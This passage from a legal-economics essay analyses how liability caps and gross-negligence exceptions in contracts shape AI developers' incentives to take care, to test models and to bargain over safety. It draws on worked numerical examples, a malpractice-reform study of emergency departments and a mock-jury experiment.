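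Ramakrishnan relies on this point when he defends negligence over strict liability for AI catastrophes. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion could cause a catastrophe that does $200 billion in damage, and it can buy a basic, advanced or comprehensive set of safety measures. He argues that negligence law gives it a significant incentive to buy the two more expensive sets. The table works through his figures, assuming a court would treat anything less than the comprehensive set as negligent.

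| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Cost plus expected liability for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $200 million |

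The comprehensive measures are by far the best for society, but a developer that cares only about money chooses the basic ones. If the court accepted the advanced measures as reasonable, the developer would owe nothing after buying them. Their total cost to it would fall to $50 million, and it would choose them over the basic ones. A court can therefore sometimes get more care from a developer with limited assets by demanding less. This supports a modest minimum standard of care, but only if the developer knows in advance where the court will set it.

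Ramakrishnan accepts that even negligence law gives a developer too little incentive to be careful when the harm exceeds what it can pay. He adds that a ruinous lawsuit could make a developer more reckless, because one that expects to lose everything may rush out a still riskier product in the hope of earning enough to survive. A large claim by customers after a liability cap fails could have the same effect.

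A developer with limited assets also has little reason to buy insurance. If a developer with $2 billion bought $10 billion of cover, four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear itself. Governments can require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (2005) warns that such requirements can keep smaller companies out of an activity even when it would be desirable for them to take part. It also warns that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care if the insurer cannot see how careful a company is.

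### Strangers among the victims

If the model would destroy strangers' equipment instead of the banks', the exception does not affect the developer's choice, because the cap does not bind strangers. A developer that can pay $10 billion faces an expected cost of $100 million, so it delays regardless of what its contracts say.

When both customers and strangers are at risk, the exception matters only if the strangers' share of the loss is fairly small. Suppose strangers would bear 30% of the $10 billion loss. Their claims have an expected cost of $30 million, which is not enough to justify the delay. The banks' claims would add as much as $70 million, depending on the chance of a finding of gross negligence, so the developer delays if that chance exceeds about 14%. If strangers would bear more than 40% of the loss, their claims alone justify the delay. The computer worm in the earlier example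 did 95% of its damage to strangers, so the exception would have given its developer almost no additional reason to be careful.

The exception can even hurt strangers if the developer cannot pay everyone. Suppose an accident costs strangers $4 billion and customers $4 billion, and the developer has only $2 billion. The developer loses all of it whether or not the $5 million cap on customers' claims holds. If the cap holds, the strangers receive almost all of the money. If a finding of gross negligence removes the cap, and the two groups' claims rank equally in bankruptcy, each group receives $1 billion.

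### Care above the minimum standard

The exception gives a developer a reason to avoid gross negligence but no direct reason to do better than that. Suppose the developer has delayed the release, and an outside evaluation costing $10 million would cut the risk from 0.4% to 0.2%, preventing $20 million of expected harm. If skipping the evaluation would be only ordinary negligence, the cap applies, and doing the evaluation reduces the developer's expected liability by only $10,000.

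The developer cannot be sure where a court would draw the line between ordinary and gross negligence. Calfee and Craswell analysed how a company behaves when it is unsure what legal standard it must meet, first in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) and again in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

In their working paper, x is the amount of risk that a company takes, L(x) is the expected harm to others, and F(x) is the chance that a court would hold the company liable. The company's expected liability is F(x) × L(x). At the best level of risk for society, x*, the following expression gives the company's gain from taking slightly more risk:

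[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

L′ and F′ are the rates at which expected harm and the chance of liability rise as the company takes more risk. The company takes too much risk if the expression is positive and is too cautious if it is negative.

When a company takes more risk, it expects to escape paying for some of the additional harm, because a court may not hold it liable. But the additional risk also makes liability for the entire harm more likely. Uncertainty about liability can therefore make one company careless and another overcautious, depending on which effect is larger.

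Both results can occur under an exception for gross negligence. Suppose developers A and B have each delayed a release like this one, but neither is sure the delay protects it from liability. Developer A kept poor records of its tests, so a court is much more likely to find A grossly negligent than B. Each can take one further precaution for $10 million. The table leaves out the small payments due under the cap.

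| | Developer A: additional month of paperwork and review | Developer B: outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to customers | Falls from $40 million to $35 million | Falls from $40 million to $20 million |
| Is it worth $10 million to society? | No | Yes |
| Chance of a gross negligence finding after an accident | Falls from 50% to 10% | Falls from 10% to 5% |
| Developer's expected liability | Falls from $20 million to $3.5 million | Falls from $4 million to $1 million |
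| Developer's choice | Takes the precaution | Skips it |

A developer is most likely to be too cautious when its level of care is close to the line between ordinary and gross negligence, because falling just below that line raises what it owes from at most $5 million to the full loss. Calfee and Craswell found that companies become overcautious because of this kind of jump. If a court charged a company only for the additional harm its carelessness caused, uncertainty would never make it too careful.

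A developer that already takes reasonable care is usually far from gross negligence, so F and F′ are both small. The first part of the expression then dominates, and the developer tends to take too little care. Most developers with capped contracts would therefore probably aim for somewhat more care than the minimum standard requires, but less than reasonable care.

Calfee and Craswell also found that, in their model, companies adjust their care in the same direction as a change in the legal standard but by a smaller amount, provided that the chance of liability does not change too abruptly. This suggests that if a contract lowers the effective standard from ordinary negligence to gross negligence, the developer will take less care, but the drop will be smaller than the gap between the two standards.

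Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, write that a rational company may change its behaviour only slightly when the law becomes less certain, even though the uncertainty can cost it a lot. They think this helps explain why large companies will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. For the same reason, a developer might prefer a high liability cap that always applies over a low one that a jury could remove.

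### Bargaining over safety

Customers can also pay a developer more to be careful. In the example, the delay would save the banks $60 million in expected losses. If they knew this, they could offer the developer $50 million more for a delayed release. After covering the cost of the delay, the developer would gain $10 million. The banks would also gain $10 million, and the accident would become less likely even though the contract capped the developer's liability.

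Weil and Arnold made a related argument to California's AI working group in April 2025. They want strong liability for harm to third parties, who have no contract with the developer and so cannot bargain for safety or a lower price. But they would give developers, users and intermediaries wide freedom to waive liability or divide it among themselves, which they argue would reduce excessive litigation. They add that efficient bargaining requires full information, so safety reports and outside evaluations would improve contracts as well as lawsuits.

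This is a good argument for letting informed businesses cap liability for ordinary negligence. A bank with its own backups and insurance may prefer a cheaper model to a right to sue. The argument is weaker for gross negligence, which Weil and Arnold do not discuss separately.

One difficulty is that information can cost more than it is worth to any single bank. If there are 1,000 banks of equal size, the delay is worth $60,000 to each. None would spend $1 million to find out whether the developer needed to delay, although together they would gain far more than that. A published evaluation could solve this problem, as Weil and Arnold suggest, if it covers the relevant danger.

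A harder problem is that the developer can become careless after the contract is signed. A bank that signs a three-year contract in January may know everything about the model it is buying, but it cannot know whether the developer will rush out an untested update in June. By then the price is fixed, and the developer keeps all the money it saves by skipping the test. An exception for gross negligence protects the bank without requiring it to predict how the developer will behave.

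Weil and Arnold's concern about excessive litigation also counts less against this exception. They worry least about it where the event that triggers liability is clear and rare, as with extreme risks, and most in fields such as health care, where injuries are common even when everyone is careful. A lawsuit over a catastrophe caused by a grossly careless release is much closer to the first case.

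Weil and Arnold also support using indemnities to allocate liability, but an indemnity can leave the developer paying nothing for the harm it does to third parties. To preserve the developer's incentive to be careful, their exception for third-party harm would have to limit indemnities too.

### The incentive not to test

Because knowledge can turn ordinary negligence into gross negligence, a developer may prefer not to know. Suppose a new model is equally likely to have the dangerous fault from the bank example or no fault, and a $1 million test would show which. If the test finds the fault, releasing the model immediately would almost certainly be gross negligence, so the developer would choose the $40 million delay. Testing therefore has an expected cost of $21 million. It reduces the banks' expected losses by $30 million, from $50 million to $20 million, so it is worth doing overall.

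If the developer releases the model immediately without testing, its expected cost is $50 million times the chance that it is found grossly negligent. If that chance is 20%, the expected cost is $10 million, and the developer has no financial reason to test. If failing to test is itself likely to count as gross negligence, the chance might be 70%. The expected cost is then $35 million, and the developer is better off testing.

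California's rule encourages testing more than New York's does, because skipping a basic test can itself be gross negligence in California, while not knowing about a risk can help a company's defence in New York.

Ramakrishnan describes this problem for tort law generally, without discussing waivers. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid finding out that a product is dangerous. Lawsuits can give them another, because test results may help victims prove that the product caused their harm as well as that the company knew of the danger. He points out that makers of toxic substances have long behaved this way. The problem may be worse for AI, because regulators can require tests of drugs, cars and chemicals but have had much less power over AI models. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

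The incentive can also affect how developers release a model. Victims find it harder to trace an attack to a model whose weights anyone can download. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a reason to choose that more dangerous kind of release, although a jury could hold the choice against them.

A developer could also run the tests but write down less about them. Staff might report a worrying result by phone or describe it vaguely. Sparse records can leave engineers without information they need later, and they are harder for a court to detect than a missing test. They are also risky for the developer, because employees can testify about what they said and a missing record looks suspicious.

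Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that would make it more expensive for developers to remain ignorant of the harm they cause. One would impose additional damages on a developer that negligently harmed someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. Another would do the same if the developer had not hired competent, independent investigators. After some catastrophes, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had not used such investigators, or had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer took. A legislature could apply the same idea to contracts by voiding the liability cap of any developer whose model had not been independently tested.

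He doubts that changes like these would be enough. He thinks the law should require developers to investigate their risks and give independent parties the power to check that they have done so before anyone is hurt.

### Emergency rooms after the standard changed

Three American states have run something close to an experiment on the difference between ordinary and gross negligence. Texas changed its malpractice law in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina changed theirs in 2005, so that patients could win a claim over emergency care only by proving gross negligence or, in Texas, its equivalent. A contract waiving claims for ordinary negligence would have had much the same effect on patients.

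*The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) examined whether doctors changed how they practised. Many doctors say that fear of lawsuits makes them order unnecessary scans and hospital stays, so weaker liability should have reduced both. The researchers studied 3,868,110 emergency visits by Medicare patients to 1,166 hospitals between 1997 and 2011. They compared the change in each of the three states with the change in nearby states without such laws, adjusting for patients' characteristics and lasting differences between hospitals.

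The table shows the estimated effect of each state's law, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| State | Visits with a CT or MRI scan (percentage points) | Visits ending in hospital admission (percentage points) | Average charge per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | +0.2 (−1.2 to 1.6) | 0.0 (−0.9 to 0.9) | +1.2% (−1.4 to 3.8) |
| Georgia | +0.6 (−3.3 to 4.5) | −0.2 (−1.2 to 0.9) | −3.6% (−6.2 to −0.9) |
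| South Carolina | 0.0 (−0.9 to 1.0) | −0.2 (−4.0 to 1.4) | +1.2% (−2.2 to 4.6) |

Only the fall in Georgia's charges was statistically significant, and Waxman and colleagues could not rule out changes in billing as the cause. Some of the other estimates are too imprecise to exclude a moderate effect. Still, doctors in the three states seem to have kept ordering about as many scans as before, even though lawyers and journalists there said the new standard gave doctors "virtual immunity". Waxman and colleagues concluded that legal risk motivates doctors less than doctors believe.

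AI developers may not behave like these doctors, so capping their liability for ordinary negligence could make more difference to their caution. Hospitals usually earn money from an extra scan, while a developer loses money by delaying a release. Doctors also meet the patients they might injure, and most have malpractice insurance, so a lawsuit may never have threatened much of their own money. A developer choosing between a $40 million delay and an immediate launch has a much stronger financial reason to respond to a change in its liability.

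The study also measured how much care doctors gave without counting medical errors or following patients' health, so it could not show whether doctors became more careless in ways that do not appear on a bill. Above all, patients in all three states could still sue for gross negligence, so the results cannot show what doctors would have done without that minimum standard. The California Supreme Court's survey of camps and speedways does not help either, because it counted businesses rather than accidents.

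### Jurors near a legal threshold

A developer's choice also depends on how juries behave. If jurors knew that a finding of gross negligence would raise the banks' damages from $5 million to $10 billion, some might stretch the facts to reach it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested a similar possibility in an experiment published in November 2026.

The researchers recruited 199 American adults online to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories in which generative AI contributed to an accident, such as the loss of a company's files, and divided the fault between the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI. Some participants then learned about a legal rule under which a small change in these percentages could greatly change the compensation, such as a rule that victims receive nothing if they are 50% or more at fault. An on-screen calculator showed the compensation in dollars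 for each answer. The other participants learned only about rules without such a threshold. Everyone then divided the fault again.

Few participants moved across a threshold. Those who had learned about one did so in 10 of 258 judgments, and the other group in 3 of 131. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. When Nguyen and colleagues combined the results for all four, participants who knew about a threshold were 3.9 percentage points more likely to end up on the side that favoured the victim (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

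Participants who did cross a threshold rarely admitted that money was the reason. One raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly the figure that triggered greater liability, after assuming that the company had promised to keep the user's data safe. The story contained no such promise. Another reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

An effect of this size would change the developer's decision in the bank example only if the developer was already close to indifferent between releasing the model and delaying. The developer would delay if the effect raised the chance of a finding of gross negligence from 37% to 41%, but would still release the model if the chance had started at 20%.

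The effect on findings of gross negligence could be larger. A juror who changes 50% to 49% can see that he is adjusting a number, but "extreme departure" has no number, and two honest jurors can apply it differently. The sums in the experiment were also small compared with a $10 billion loss, and the participants did not discuss their answers. But a real jury might never hear about the cap, because the judge can have the jury decide only whether the developer was grossly negligent and apply the contract afterwards.

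The experiment also showed that some jurors may blame the AI instead of the company behind it. 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system before Nguyen and colleagues told them that it cannot legally bear any. Once told, participants moved at least part of that blame to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI. On a stricter measure, which counted only increases beyond a proportional rise in everyone's share, this happened in 26 of 95. If real jurors do the same, a developer has somewhat less to fear from a lawsuit, particularly where the customer chose how to use the model.
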